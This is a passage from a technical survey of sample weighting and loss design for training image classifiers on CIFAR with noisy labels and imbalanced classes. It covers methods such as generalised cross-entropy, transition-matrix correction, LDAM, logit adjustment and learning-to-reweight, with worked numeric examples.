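| 0.1 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.93 | 0.90 |

For the cat photograph with the label "truck", *p* is 0.09 and the weight at *q* = 0.7 is 0.19. This reduces the push towards "truck" from 0.91 to 0.17. A correctly labelled photograph of a truck with the same scores gets the same weight.

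Because *p* equals *e* to the power of minus the cross-entropy loss, generalised cross-entropy's weight p^q equals *e* to the power −*q* × loss. *Constrained Instance and Class Reweighting for Robust Learning under Label Noise* (Kumar and Amid, 2021) derives weights of the same form by minimising a batch's total weighted loss while keeping the weights within a set distance of equal weights. With one common measure of distance, the weights are *e* to the power −loss/λ, rescaled to add up to 1 across the batch. Setting λ = 1.43 gives weights in the same proportions as generalised cross-entropy with *q* = 0.7. With another measure, the weights are proportional to 1/(loss + μ), which falls more slowly at high losses. The user must tune both λ and μ.

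Generalised cross-entropy is only roughly symmetric. For ten classes and *q* = 0.7, the sum over labels lies between 11.4 and 12.9, whereas for cross-entropy it has no upper limit. Zhang and Sabuncu used this narrow range to bound the harm from uniform noise. The network that is best on the noisy labels has a clean risk above the lowest possible one by at most

η × (c^(1 − q) − 1) / (q × (c − 1 − ηc))

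The bound is 0.11 at a noise rate of η = 0.4, on a loss that runs from 0 to 1.43. At η = 0.8 it is 1.14, which guarantees almost nothing. Raising *q* tightens the bound but slows learning, and the theory does not determine the best value. Zhang and Sabuncu chose 0.7 after trying several values on CIFAR-10.

They also proposed a truncated version, which ignores every image to whose label the network assigns a probability below 0.5. This would exclude nearly all the images early in training, so they trained on the full set for 40 epochs on CIFAR-10 and 80 on CIFAR-100 before dropping any.

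Both versions assume that the network gives wrong labels low probability. Flips between similar classes undermine this assumption. On CIFAR-10 with such flips, the untruncated loss did not improve on cross-entropy overall. Zhang and Sabuncu suspected that the networks had become confident in the wrong labels.

### Normalised losses and their successors

Ma and colleagues found a way to make any loss symmetric. They divide the loss under the given label by the sum of the losses under all labels:

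normalised loss = (loss under the given label) / (sum of the losses under all labels)

The normalised cross-entropy values for all the labels add up to 1. For the cat photograph, they are 0.10 for "cat", 0.33 for "dog" and 0.57 for "truck".

Networks trained with a normalised loss alone underfit, meaning that they fail to learn even the correct labels well. Ma and colleagues traced this to the denominator, which can grow while the probability of the labelled class stays put. Suppose the network leaves cat at 0.665 but moves the rest from 0.245 and 0.090 to 0.334 and 0.001. The normalised loss for "cat" halves, from 0.10 to 0.05, although the network is no surer that the picture shows a cat. (Their paper has the denominator largest when the other classes share the remaining probability equally. It is in fact smallest then.)

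Their remedy adds a second symmetric loss. They call a loss active if its formula has a term only for the labelled class, as in cross-entropy, and passive if it also has terms for other classes, as in mean absolute error. A weighted sum of a symmetric active loss and a symmetric passive loss is still symmetric. They tried two passive losses, mean absolute error and reverse cross-entropy, which swaps the roles of the label and the prediction. With softmax probabilities these equal 2(1 − *p*) and 4(1 − *p*), so they differ only by a factor of two. The balance between the active and passive parts matters, and their best multipliers were 1 and 1 on CIFAR-10, and 10 and 0.1 on CIFAR-100. The proof of noise tolerance holds for any positive multipliers, so it can't be used to choose them.

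Recent work keeps the symmetry condition or the active-passive split but aims to build the loss less arbitrarily. *Robust Classification with Noisy Labels Based on Posterior Maximization* (2025) derives the active and passive parts from a single measure of the distance between probability distributions, so choosing the active part determines the passive one. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) gives a general method for making a non-symmetric loss symmetric. Applied to generalised cross-entropy, it yields a family that runs from the unhinged loss, which is linear and unbounded, to mean absolute error. Subtracting from each loss its average over all labels produces such a family of symmetric losses, since the losses then always sum to zero over the labels. Cross-entropy treated this way becomes the average score minus the score of the labelled class.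 Its gradient never vanishes, even on images the network has already learned, whereas the gradient of mean absolute error vanishes on images whose labels the network assigns a very low probability.

### Correcting the loss with the matrix

Patrini and colleagues gave two ways to correct an ordinary loss for label noise when the transition matrix *T* is known. If the only classes are cats and dogs, and 40% of each carry the other's label, each row of *T* contains a 0.6 and a 0.4.

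Backward correction multiplies the list of losses by the inverse of *T*. In this example, an image labelled "cat" gets the loss

3 × (loss under "cat") − 2 × (loss under "dog")

and an image labelled "dog" gets the reverse. For a real cat, 60% of the labels lead to the first formula and 40% to the second, and the average is exactly the loss under "cat". The corrected loss therefore equals the clean loss on average, for any network.

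However, the corrected loss can be negative for a single image. If the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 on a picture labelled "cat", the loss is −4.3, and it falls without limit as the probability of "dog" approaches zero. *SIGUA* (2018) notes that a flexible network can reduce its loss this way by memorising the training data. Inverting the matrix is also numerically unstable when its rows are nearly alike.

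Forward correction needs no inverse. It multiplies the network's predicted probabilities by the transpose of *T*, which converts a forecast of the true class into a forecast of the noisy label, and then applies cross-entropy. If the network gives "cat" a probability of 1, the corrected forecast is 0.6 for the label "cat" and 0.4 for "dog". Cats mislabelled as dogs are consistent with this forecast, so they push the network less towards predicting "dog". Patrini and colleagues proved that the network with the lowest corrected loss on noisy data also has the lowest ordinary loss on clean data. In their experiments, forward correction usually beat backward correction.

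The proof again assumes unlimited data. Zhang and Sabuncu observed that if a network can memorise the training set, and the diagonal entries of *T* are the largest, the forward-corrected loss is lowest when the network assigns probability 1 to every training label. For a cat labelled "dog", the loss is 0.92 if the network is certain of "cat" and 0.51 if it is certain of "dog". Memorising the wrong label therefore still lowers the loss, but only by 0.41, whereas under plain cross-entropy the reduction has no limit.

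### Estimating the matrix

In practice the matrix *T* is unknown, so Patrini and colleagues estimate it from the noisy labels alone. They train a network on those labels and, for each class, find the image with the highest predicted probability of belonging to that class. They treat this image as a perfect example of the class and use the network's probabilities for it as the corresponding row of *T*. The method assumes that every class has a perfect example and that the network predicts the noisy labels accurately.

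Estimating the matrix can fail badly on CIFAR-100. With 60% of the labels flipped to the next class in a group of similar ones, forward correction reached 68.4% accuracy with the true matrix but 15.9% with the estimate, slightly below the 17.1% of plain training. Patrini and colleagues suggested that CIFAR-100 has too few images per class. The recipe also has a flaw at this noise rate, because it treats the image with the highest predicted probability for a class as a true member of that class. If 60% of beavers are labelled "dolphin" but only 40% of dolphins are, the image with the highest probability for "dolphin" is likely to be a beaver. The estimated matrix then shows most labels as right when most are wrong, and the mistake can't be detected from the noisy labels alone.

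A trusted set can. Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2018), in *Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks*, introduced Gold Loss Correction, or GLC, which works in three steps:

1. Train a network on the noisy labels.
2. For each class, average that network's probabilities over the trusted images of the class. The average is the class's row of *T*.
3. Train a new network, with forward correction on the noisy images and ordinary cross-entropy on the trusted ones.

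In the beaver example, the network would give the trusted dolphins an average probability of about 0.4 for their own label and 0.6 for the next class, which is the correct row. Averaging all the predicted probabilities also uses a small trusted set more efficiently than counting which class the network ranks first, which matters on CIFAR-100, where each row has 100 entries.

GLC assumes that, once the picture is known, the noisy label gives no further information about the true class. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that their artificial noise violates this assumption, because they generate the wrong labels from the true ones. They argue that the violation does little harm when each picture clearly belongs to one class. GLC also depends on its first network predicting the noisy labels well. A long-tailed training set contains few real trucks, so the network's average prediction over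 the trusted trucks reflects that scarcity as well as the labelling errors.

### Importance weights for noisy labels

The matrix can also supply a sample weight. Liu and Tao (2014), in *Classification with Noisy Labels by Importance Reweighting*, showed for two classes that any loss gives the clean risk on average if each image has the weight

weight = (probability of the given label as the true class) / (probability of the given label under the noise)

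For an unmistakable cat in the example with 40% errors, the weight is 1/0.6 = 1.67 if the label is "cat" and 0/0.4 = 0 if it is "dog". The wrong labels drop out, and the larger weight on the right ones makes up for them. Because these weights are never negative, the loss cannot fall without limit, as it can under backward correction. *Analysis of classifiers robust to noisy labels* (2021) extends the method to many classes and uses the transition matrix to compute the noisy probability.

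When 40% of the labels in a ten-class dataset are wrong, with the errors spread evenly over the nine incorrect classes, the noisy probability is 0.044 + 0.556*p*. The weight is 0.2 for *p* = 0.01, 1.0 for *p* = 0.1 and 1.65 for *p* = 0.9. The weight rises with *p*, like the hidden weight in generalised cross-entropy, but here the noise rate determines the curve. With no noise, the weight is 1 for every image.

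Liu and Tao's guarantee holds only if the noisy-label probabilities and the noise rates are accurate. They estimate the rate at which cats are mislabelled "dog" as the smallest probability of "dog" that any image receives, which requires at least one picture that is certainly a cat. To estimate the probabilities, they recommend methods such as kernel density estimation, which averages over nearby examples. This works when each example has few measurements, but a CIFAR photograph has 3,072. A deep network can supply the probabilities instead, but one that has memorised the training set gives every training label a probability of 1. Liu and Tao's formula then gives right and wrong labels the same weight, which amounts to plain training.

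### Keeping the low-loss images

The remaining rules need no matrix. They exploit the head start of correct labels by trusting images with a low loss.

Self-paced learning does this with a threshold. It minimises

Σ (w × loss) − λ × Σ w

over both the network and the weights *w*, which lie between 0 and 1. An image contributes *w* × (loss − λ), so its best weight is 1 if its loss is below λ and 0 otherwise. Training alternates between choosing the weights and updating the network. Zhang and Sabuncu noted that their truncated loss leads to almost the same procedure. The user must set λ. If it is too low, the network never sees the harder correct images. If it is too high, the wrong labels come in as well.

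*MentorNet* (2017) replaces the fixed threshold with a second network that learns from data how to weight the classifier's training images. Kumar and Amid's comparison of methods lists MentorNet as requiring some clean labels, so it assumes that what it learns from those labels applies to the rest of the training data. Methods that learn weights from a trusted set develop the same idea.

*Co-teaching* (2018) trains two networks side by side. In each batch, each network picks the images on which its loss is lowest, and the other network trains on them. If a network chose its own training images, it would keep choosing the mislabelled ones it had already fitted. The exchange reduces this effect. The share of images to keep should be close to the share of correct labels, which is usually unknown. Pan, Wei and colleagues (2025) note in *Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking* that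 users must also adjust the share they keep during training. *Co-teaching* gives no theoretical guarantee and leaves that to future work. The nearest result to such a guarantee is the theorem of Han, Huang and colleagues on two-layer networks.

DivideMix (Li, Socher and Hoi, 2020) estimates the split by fitting a mixture of two bell curves to the losses of all the training images. It assumes the curve with the lower mean represents the correctly labelled images. Suppose the lower curve has a mean of 0.1, a standard deviation of 0.1 and 60% of the images, and the upper one has a mean of 0.6, a standard deviation of 0.2 and 40%. An image with a loss of 0.3 then has a 56% probability of belonging to the lower curve. DivideMix uses this probability as the weight on the given label when blending it with the networks' own guess, so the blend here would be 56% label and 44% guess.

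A mixture model fitted to the losses needs separate peaks for correct and wrong labels. Shu and colleagues found that when labels are flipped between similar classes, the losses of correctly and wrongly labelled images nearly coincide. Rare classes also blur the peaks, because their correctly labelled images have high losses. Pan and colleagues also found overlap with human labelling errors. In a version of CIFAR-10N with 40% wrong labels, some correctly labelled dogs had losses as high as those of cats labelled "dog".

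Another rule uses the trend of the predictions as well as the size of the loss. On a correctly labelled dog, the predicted probability of "dog" usually rises faster than that of any other class, even if it is still low. On a cat labelled "dog", the probability of "cat" rises slightly faster. The rule keeps an image if the gap between the given label's probability and that of every other class tends to rise over the epochs. It assumes that the true class is the most common label for each kind of image, so it fails when more than half of a class's labels are flipped to one other class.

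Blending in the network's guess also assumes that the guess is better than the label it replaces. Fan and Li (2026), in *Stop Replacing Noise with Noise*, tested this on CIFAR-100N, where 40% of the labels are wrong. Among images that the loss rated as very probably clean, the guess matched the given label 99.7% of the time but was correct for only 74.7%, because the network had learned the annotators' mistakes. A blend of the DivideMix type also raises the weight of the guess whenever it lowers the weight of the label, even if both are wrong. Fan and Li's method, TRACE, scores the guess separately by its confidence and reduces the image's total weight when neither the label nor the guess scores well. Adding TRACE to DivideMix raised accuracy by 0.8 points on average over ten settings with artificial noise. The separate score filters out only doubtful guesses, so confident but wrong ones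 can still get through.

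## Weights and margins for rare classes, and when weighting stops working

Unlike images with suspect labels, images of rare classes need more influence on training. Most remedies start from the class sizes, which are easy to count from the training labels. They change either the weight on each image's loss or the class scores used to compute that loss.

### Weights from class sizes

Inverse-frequency weighting gives every image of class *c* the weight

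w_c = n / (C × n_c)

where *n* is the number of training images, *C* the number of classes and *n_c* the size of the class. In the earlier example with 5,000 cats and 50 trucks, a cat gets a weight of 0.505 and a truck 50.5. Each class then has a total weight of 2,525, so the pushes on the truck score balance when the network gives "truck" an average probability of one half instead of 0.01. As Zhao and Thrampoulidis explain, this weighting is statistically optimal for balanced accuracy, the average of the per-class accuracies, if the data are unlimited.

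Large weights make training uneven when data is limited. A random batch of 128 images from this set contains 1.3 trucks on average, and 28% of batches contain none. Some steps depend on cats alone, and others depend mainly on one or two trucks, each with 100 times the weight of a cat. Wang, Tong and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Loss Reweighting for Imbalance Learning as an Inverse Problem* that inverse-frequency weights lowered accuracy from 36.78% to 25.25% on CIFAR-100 at an imbalance factor of 200.

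Cui, Jia and colleagues (2019), in *Class-Balanced Loss Based on Effective Number of Samples*, derived milder weights from the idea that each new image of a class adds less than the one before. They treat a class as a region of volume *N* and each image as a patch of volume 1 that lands in it at random. If the images so far cover a volume *E*, the next one falls inside the covered part with probability *E*/*N* and adds nothing. Otherwise it adds 1. The expected volume after *n* images is the effective number:

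effective number = (1 − βⁿ) / (1 − β), with β = (N − 1)/N

Each class's weight is the reciprocal of its effective number, rescaled so that the weights sum to *C*. Setting β to 0 gives equal weights, and as β approaches 1 the weights approach inverse frequency. At β = 0.9999, 5,000 images count as 3,935 and 50 images as 49.9, so a truck gets about 79 times the weight of a cat, compared with 100 times under inverse frequency. The table shows the ratio between the weights of the smallest and largest classes at an imbalance factor of 100.

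| β | CIFAR-10 (50 and 5,000 images) | CIFAR-100 (5 and 500 images) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.0 | 2.4 |
| 0.99 | 2.5 | 20 |
| 0.999 | 20 | 79 |
| 0.9999 | 79 | 98 |

The best value of β on CIFAR-10 was 0.9999 at every imbalance factor. On CIFAR-100 it ranged from 0.9 to 0.999, and at a factor of 100 it was 0.9, which makes the weights nearly equal. Cui and colleagues attribute the difference to CIFAR-100's narrower classes, which contain fewer distinct kinds of image. However, β = 0.9 means that *N* is 10, and it is hard to believe that ten photographs could cover all the variation in a class. In practice, β is a tuning parameter that sets the strength of the weighting, from none to full.

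### Focal loss

The focal loss ignores class sizes and looks only at how well the network classifies each image:

focal loss = −(1 − p)^γ × ln p

Here *p* is the probability of the labelled class, and γ, usually between 0.5 and 2, sets how strongly the loss favours hard images. For the cat photograph in the earlier examples, with γ = 2, the factor (1 − p)^γ is 0.11 if the label is "cat" and 0.83 if it is "truck". The factor also changes with *p*, which adds to the gradient, so the gradient with respect to the scores is 0.29 times the cross-entropy gradient for "cat" and 1.22 times for "truck".

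Like any rule based on the loss alone, the focal loss gives the same weight to a genuine truck and a cat mislabelled as a truck if their scores are the same. Cui and colleagues also point out that difficulty has no direct connection with class size, and they multiply the focal loss by their class-balanced weight to account for both. Without the class weight, the focal loss left the error on CIFAR-10 almost unchanged at an imbalance factor of 100.

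### Larger margins for smaller classes

Cao, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Imbalanced Datasets with Label-Distribution-Aware Margin Loss*, change the scores instead of the weights. An image's margin is the score of its labelled class minus the highest other score, and a class's margin is the smallest margin among its training images. If the network classifies every training image correctly, the test error of class *j* is at most roughly

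(1/γ_j) × √(complexity / n_j)

plus a smaller term. In this formula γ_j is the margin of the class, not the focal-loss setting, and the complexity measures how flexible the network is. A rare class can make up for its small *n_j* with a larger margin.

With two classes, moving the boundary towards the cats widens the trucks' margin by as much as it narrows the cats'. The best split therefore minimises 1/(γ₁√n₁) + 1/(γ₂√n₂) with γ₁ + γ₂ fixed. Setting the derivative to zero gives γ₁²√n₁ = γ₂²√n₂, so each margin should be proportional to 1/n^(1/4). With 5,000 cats and 50 trucks, the trucks' margin should be 3.2 times the cats', or 76% of the gap between the classes. This lowers the bound by 21% compared with an equal split.

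The resulting loss, called LDAM, subtracts Δ_y = K/n_y^(1/4) from the score of the labelled class before the softmax:

loss = −ln( e^(z_y − Δ_y) / (e^(z_y − Δ_y) + Σ e^(z_j)) )

The sum is over the other classes, and the user tunes the constant *K*. LDAM also rescales the last layer's input and its parameter vector for each class to length 1, because otherwise a network could meet any fixed margin by scaling up all its scores.

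The derivation covers two classes, and the extension to more is by analogy. The exponent also depends on the bound: with a tighter kind of bound it would be 1/3 instead of 1/4. The theory assumes that the network can separate the classes, and without class weights the loss does little when they overlap. For two overlapping classes and unlimited data, minimising it makes the network answer "truck" when

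P(truck) / P(cat) > s(Δ_cat) / s(Δ_truck), with s(Δ) = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ))

For positive margins, *s* lies between ½ and 1, so the odds of "truck" must exceed 1 to 2 whatever the margins are. Balanced accuracy requires a threshold of 1 to 100.

LDAM therefore also benefits from class weights. Cao and colleagues (2019) train with equal weights first and add the class weights when they cut the learning rate. They waited because weighting from the start produced worse features before the cut than plain training did. They tested the features by training a linear classifier on them with a large balanced dataset. The small steps after the cut keep the network close to what it has already learned. With this schedule, plain inverse-frequency weights worked as well as those of Cui and colleagues.

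### Logit adjustment

Logits are another name for scores. Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues proposed logit adjustment in *Long-tail learning via logit adjustment* (2020). On a balanced test set, the best answer is the class under which the picture is most likely. By Bayes' rule, that likelihood is proportional to P(class | picture)/π, where π is the class's share of the training set. Plain training estimates P(class | picture), so one can subtract ln π from each score after training. Alternatively, one can add ln π during training and leave it out at test time:

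loss = −ln( π_y e^(z_y) / Σ π_j e^(z_j) )

The method is consistent, meaning that with unlimited data and a flexible enough network it achieves the best possible balanced accuracy. At the lowest loss, the adjusted probabilities equal the true ones, so π_y e^(z_y) is proportional to P(class *y* | picture). Dividing by π_y shows that e^(z_y) is proportional to the likelihood of the picture under class *y*, so picking the class with the highest score maximises balanced accuracy. For example, if a plainly trained network gives a picture a 5% chance of being a truck, the odds are 1 to 19. Dividing by the training odds of 1 to 100 gives about 5.3 to 1 in favour of "truck".

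Inverse-frequency weighting is consistent too, so consistency can't decide between the two. It also presupposes correct class shares, which label noise distorts.

### When the network fits every training image

Weights change which mistakes a model makes when it can't avoid them all. A large network can fit its training set without mistakes, which leaves no trade-off for the weights to change. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (Byrd and Lipton, 2018) trained a convolutional network for 1,000 epochs to tell CIFAR-10 cats from dogs, using 5,000 images of each and weight ratios between the classes from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected the share of test images classified as dogs, but by the end that share had no clear relation to the weights.

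On the average test image, 82% of the 17 weightings agreed on the label, while 78% of runs with the same weighting but different random starts agreed. The figures are not quite comparable, because the first uses majority votes over nine runs, which remove some of the chance variation. Still, the weighting evidently mattered little more than the random start.

Byrd and Lipton also removed images from one of the two classes and reduced the weight of the other to compensate. The removal clearly shifted the balance of the predictions, but the weights did not restore it. Flipping 5% of the labels did not make the weights effective either, since the network could still fit all the training labels. The effect of the weights faded slowly, long after training accuracy had reached 100%. BERT, a language model, took more than 100 epochs to settle, although practitioners usually fine-tune it for three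 or four. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated the experiments on toy data and thinned CIFAR-10 classes and reached the same conclusion.

### A two-class example

A small calculation shows how weights lose their effect. Place 100 cats at −1 on a line and one truck at +1. Let the score for "truck" at position *x* be *ax* + *b*, so that the boundary lies at −*b*/*a*. For well-classified images, cross-entropy is almost equal to *e* to the power of minus the margin. If the truck has weight *w*, the total loss is

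w × e^(−(a + b)) + 100 × e^(−(a − b))

For a given steepness *a*, the loss is lowest when *b* = ½ ln(*w*/100), which puts the boundary at

x = ln(100/w) / (2a)

With equal weights, the boundary is at 2.3/*a*, too close to the truck. A weight of 100 moves it to 0, halfway between the classes. But because the classes are separable, increasing *a* always lowers the loss, so *a* keeps growing and the boundary approaches 0 for every weight *w*.

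| Steepness *a* | Equal weights | Truck weight 100 | Logit adjustment | Truck margin multiplied by ½ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.46 | 0 | −0.46 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 0.23 | 0 | −0.23 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0 | −0.02 | −0.30 |
| Without limit | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.33 |

Convergence is slow because *a* grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Going from a steepness of 10 to 20 takes about 22,000 times as many steps, so training usually stops while the weights still matter.

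The final boundary has the largest possible margin, so it lies halfway between the nearest training images of the two classes. That position can still disadvantage a rare class. If the images in each class follow a bell curve, the most extreme of 5,000 cats lies about 3.7 standard deviations from the cats' average, but the most extreme of 50 trucks lies only about 2.2 from theirs. A boundary halfway between these two images is about 0.7 standard deviations too close to the trucks. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues) uses extreme value theory to explain why discarding images until the classes are equal in size can help. Discarding images changes which ones lie nearest the boundary, but giving them positive weights does not.

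### What the proofs assume

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proved a version of this result. They assume that:

- the weights lie between fixed positive limits;
- the loss falls exponentially as the margin grows, as cross-entropy does;
- multiplying all the network's parameters by a number multiplies its output by a power of that number, which rules out bias terms such as *b*;
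- training separates the data at some point.

If the data are separable, a linear classifier approaches the largest-margin boundary whatever the weights. The weights affect only how fast it does so, and weights that favour the images nearest the boundary are fastest. Xu and colleagues show that as the penalty on large parameters shrinks to zero, the smallest rescaled margin of a non-linear network approaches the largest possible value. This result is weaker, because two networks can have the same smallest margin and still classify other images differently. If the data are not separable, the weights also affect the final classifier.

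In *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) let the weights change at every step and compare the result with plain training (empirical risk minimisation, or ERM). They first study a linear model with more parameters than images, trained with squared error instead of cross-entropy. Every update is a weighted sum of the training images, so the parameters can move only in directions that those images span. Only one set of parameters reachable this way fits all the labels, so any weighting that drives the training error to zero must end there. Zhai and colleagues tested this on five images of the digit 0 and one of the digit 1. Plain training, class weights and a method that keeps raising the weight of the worst-performing class all reached the same parameters.

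They extended the result to very wide, fully connected networks, which behave almost like linear models. For cross-entropy loss, the proof covers linear models, but wide networks only with a penalty on large parameters. Without the penalty, the parameters grow without limit and the linear approximation fails. The theorems also assume training without early stopping. These conditions are far from those of a convolutional network trained for 200 epochs, so the proofs suggest what may happen on CIFAR but do not establish it.

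The theorems also assume that the weights settle above zero. If a mislabelled image keeps a weight of 0.1, the network can still eventually fit the wrong label. Rules that discard suspect images give them a weight of 0, so the theorems do not apply to those rules.

### What restores the effect

Early stopping ends training while the steepness is finite. L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters, limits the steepness directly. In Byrd and Lipton's experiments it preserved part of the class weights' effect, but dropout, which does not limit the size of the parameters, did not. Class weights also kept some effect in a residual network with batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside the network. The effect disappeared when Byrd and Lipton removed the normalisation, and they could not explain why. Since the usual CIFAR networks include batch normalisation, class weights may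 keep more influence in them than the theory suggests.

Byrd and Lipton object that the strength of the weighting then depends on the size of the penalty, which has no obvious connection to class sizes. Zhai and colleagues add that a mild penalty is not enough. In their wide networks with squared error, if the penalised training loss stays below ε, the outputs differ from those of plain training by at most order √ε. For reweighting to have much effect, the penalty must therefore noticeably worsen the fit to the training data. They also cite studies of real applications in which reweighting did not significantly beat plain training, even with early stopping.

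A change to the margin can have a lasting effect only if it multiplies the scores. Adding Δ to the exponent in the example is the same as multiplying the loss by *e* to the power Δ, so an added margin acts as a weight, and its effect fades in the same way. Logit adjustment adds such a margin, and in the table it behaves like a truck weight of 10,000. Instead, multiplying the truck's margin by ½ during training leaves the final boundary at −0.33, so the truck ends up twice as far from it as the cats. Zhai and colleagues credit this distinction to Kini and colleagues, whose loss uses both kinds of change.

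LDAM's rescaling stops the scores from growing without limit, so the effect of its margin need not fade. By the same reasoning, class weights can keep their effect in a network with rescaled scores. The LDAM paper states that the method does not converge to the ordinary largest-margin solution, and training also used a substantial L2 penalty.

Another remedy changes the tail of the loss so that, for large margins, it falls as a power of the margin, such as 1/margin, instead of exponentially. Under an exponential loss, raising the margin by 4.6 cancels a weight of 100, and 4.6 is negligible once margins are large. Under a loss of 1/margin, the margin must grow 100 times as large to cancel that weight, so the weight still matters however large the margins become. Zhai and colleagues report that this approach has a proof for linear classifiers.

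### Why weighting helps early

Since the final state is so slow to arrive, the path towards it matters more in practice. The simplified linear model of Zhao and Thrampoulidis, which the first section described, also shows how much weighting shortens the delay for rare classes. They measure the delay as the time between the first and last distinctions that the network learns, divided by the time to the first. If half the classes are large and half small, with an imbalance factor *R*, the results are

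plain training: √R − 1

weights proportional to 1/√(class size): √2 × √(R + 1)/(√R + 1) − 1

At a factor of 100, these weights cut the delay from 9 to 0.29, and they keep it at or below 0.41 for every *R*. The weight multiplies the speed at which the network learns each distinction. Training reaches the same end point with or without the weights, because the model can fit every label exactly. Weighting therefore helps when training stops before the network has learned the rare classes.

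The model also explains why square-root weights may be better than full inverse-frequency weights. At a factor of 100, its formula implies that full weights would make the network separate two rare classes ten times sooner than two common ones, which reverses the original problem. The test on four MNIST digits used full weights at a factor of 10, and all classes improved together, so the model does not predict the order exactly. It also does not predict test accuracy on rare classes, so it does not contradict Cao and colleagues' (2019) finding that early weighting produces worse features.

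### Weighting as an inverse problem

Wang and colleagues start from the result they want and work back to the weights. When training on balanced classes continues long enough, a network's last-layer features tend towards a regular pattern called neural collapse. The images of each class converge to a single point, and the points for the different classes are equally far apart. In this pattern every class has the same average loss, so they take equal losses as the target. For a class with average loss *L*, they choose the weight *w* that minimises

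(w × L − mean loss)² + α(w − w₀)²

where the mean is taken over the classes, *w₀* is a starting weight, usually 1, and α controls how far the weight may move from it. The solution is

w = (mean loss × L + α w₀) / (L² + α)

Suppose a common class has a loss of 0.2 and a rare class a loss of 1.8, with α and *w₀* both 1. The common class then gets a weight of 1.15 and the rare one 0.66. This brings the weighted losses closer together, but it also weakens the training signal from the class the network classifies worst. A second factor works in the other direction by raising the weight of classes that appear in few training batches.

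On CIFAR-100 at an imbalance factor of 100, the first factor alone raised accuracy from 41.6% to 46.7%, the second alone to 45.4%, and both together to 47.9%. The formula for the first factor doesn't explain its gain, which may come from using the average loss of each class in a batch. If the training loss adds up these averages, a class with one image in the batch counts as much as a class with six.

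The theoretical link to neural collapse is also incomplete. Wang and colleagues prove that lasting differences between the class losses rule out the regular pattern, but they do not prove that equal losses produce it. As all the losses approach zero, the weights return to *w₀* and so settle at positive values, as the theorems of Zhai and colleagues require. In the linear case those theorems cover, the method would therefore end at the same classifier as plain training, and any gain would have to come from stopping earlier.

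## Learning the weights from a small trusted set

Weighting images by class size or training loss requires guessing which images help the classifier. Ren and colleagues measure directly how much each image helps. They assume that the best sample weights are those that give the classifier the lowest loss on the small trusted set. This criterion covers both wrong labels and rare classes, since either problem raises the loss on a clean, balanced set.

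### Two nested problems

Let θ stand for the classifier's parameters. The method has to solve one problem inside another:

inner problem: θ*(w) = the θ that minimises w₁ × loss₁ + … + wₙ × lossₙ on the training set

outer problem: find the weights w ≥ 0 for which θ*(w) has the lowest average loss on the trusted set

Researchers call this bilevel optimisation or meta-learning. Solving the problem exactly is impractical because testing each list of weights requires training a network from start to finish, and the list for CIFAR-10 has up to 50,000 entries.

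Even an exact solution might not help much. In the linear and very wide models that Zhai and colleagues studied, any example weights that converge to positive values produce the same classifier as unweighted training, so the final loss on the trusted set would be the same for all of them. Practical methods choose new weights at every training step, considering only the effect of the next update.

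### Learning to reweight, step by step

The method of Ren and colleagues, usually called L2RW, handles each batch as follows.

1. Draw a batch of training images and a batch of trusted images.
2. Write down a trial update in which every training image has an adjustable weight ε: θ̂ = θ − α × (ε₁g₁ + … + εₙgₙ). Here gᵢ is the gradient of image *i*'s loss and α is the step size.
3. Compute the trusted loss at θ̂, which now depends on the ε values.
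4. Find how fast the trusted loss changes as each εᵢ rises from zero. By the chain rule, the rate is −α × (g_trusted · gᵢ), where the dot product multiplies the matching entries of the two gradients and adds up the results.
5. Reverse the sign, and replace any negative result with zero.
6. Divide the results by their sum, so that the weights add up to 1. If all of them are zero, the batch has no effect.
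7. Return to θ and make the real update with these weights.

Suppose the network has two parameters, the trusted gradient is (1, 0), and the batch has three training images.

| Training gradient | Dot product with (1, 0) | After clipping | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.2) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| (−0.5, 0.5) | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.2, 1.0) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The learned weights give a gradient of (0.68, 0.36), while equal weights would give (0.17, 0.57). For a small step, the trusted loss falls in proportion to the gradient's first entry, so the learned weights lower it about four times as fast as equal weights would. The third image has the longest gradient of the three, but most of it points in a direction that does not affect the trusted loss.

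Clipping prevents negative weights. Normalising keeps the size of the training steps steady and cancels the step size for the weights, so the user has one less setting to tune. It also makes each weight relative to the others in the batch. If only one image in a batch has a positive dot product, that image gets a weight of 1, however small the product is.

The dot product sums a contribution from every layer. Ren and colleagues show that in a fully connected network each contribution is the product of two similarities, one between the two images' inputs to the layer and one between their gradients at its output. In the last layer, for example, this separates two pictures that loss-based rules cannot tell apart, a cat mislabelled "truck" and a genuine truck, both scored 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for truck.

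Suppose the trusted set holds one cat and one truck that get the same scores. Suppose also that the features of two images have a similarity of 1 if they show the same class and 0.1 if they don't. For both training pictures, the dot product of the score gradients is −0.245 with the trusted cat and 1.331 with the trusted truck. The totals are

mislabelled cat: 1 × (−0.245) + 0.1 × 1.331 = −0.112

genuine truck: 0.1 × (−0.245) + 1 × 1.331 = 1.306

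The cat gets a weight of zero and the truck a positive one, although their losses are equal. This separation depends on the features. If the similarity between classes were 0.2, the cat's total would be slightly positive. The separation also depends on which images are in the trusted set, so Wu, Stein and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Select Pivotal Samples for Meta Re-weighting*, cluster the training images by their gradients to choose which ones people should check and add to the set.

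Ren and colleagues examined the weights that a half-trained network gave to images it had never seen, some of which were wrongly labelled because of background flips. Most of the wrongly labelled images got a weight of zero.

### Meta-Weight-Net: a learned curve from loss to weight

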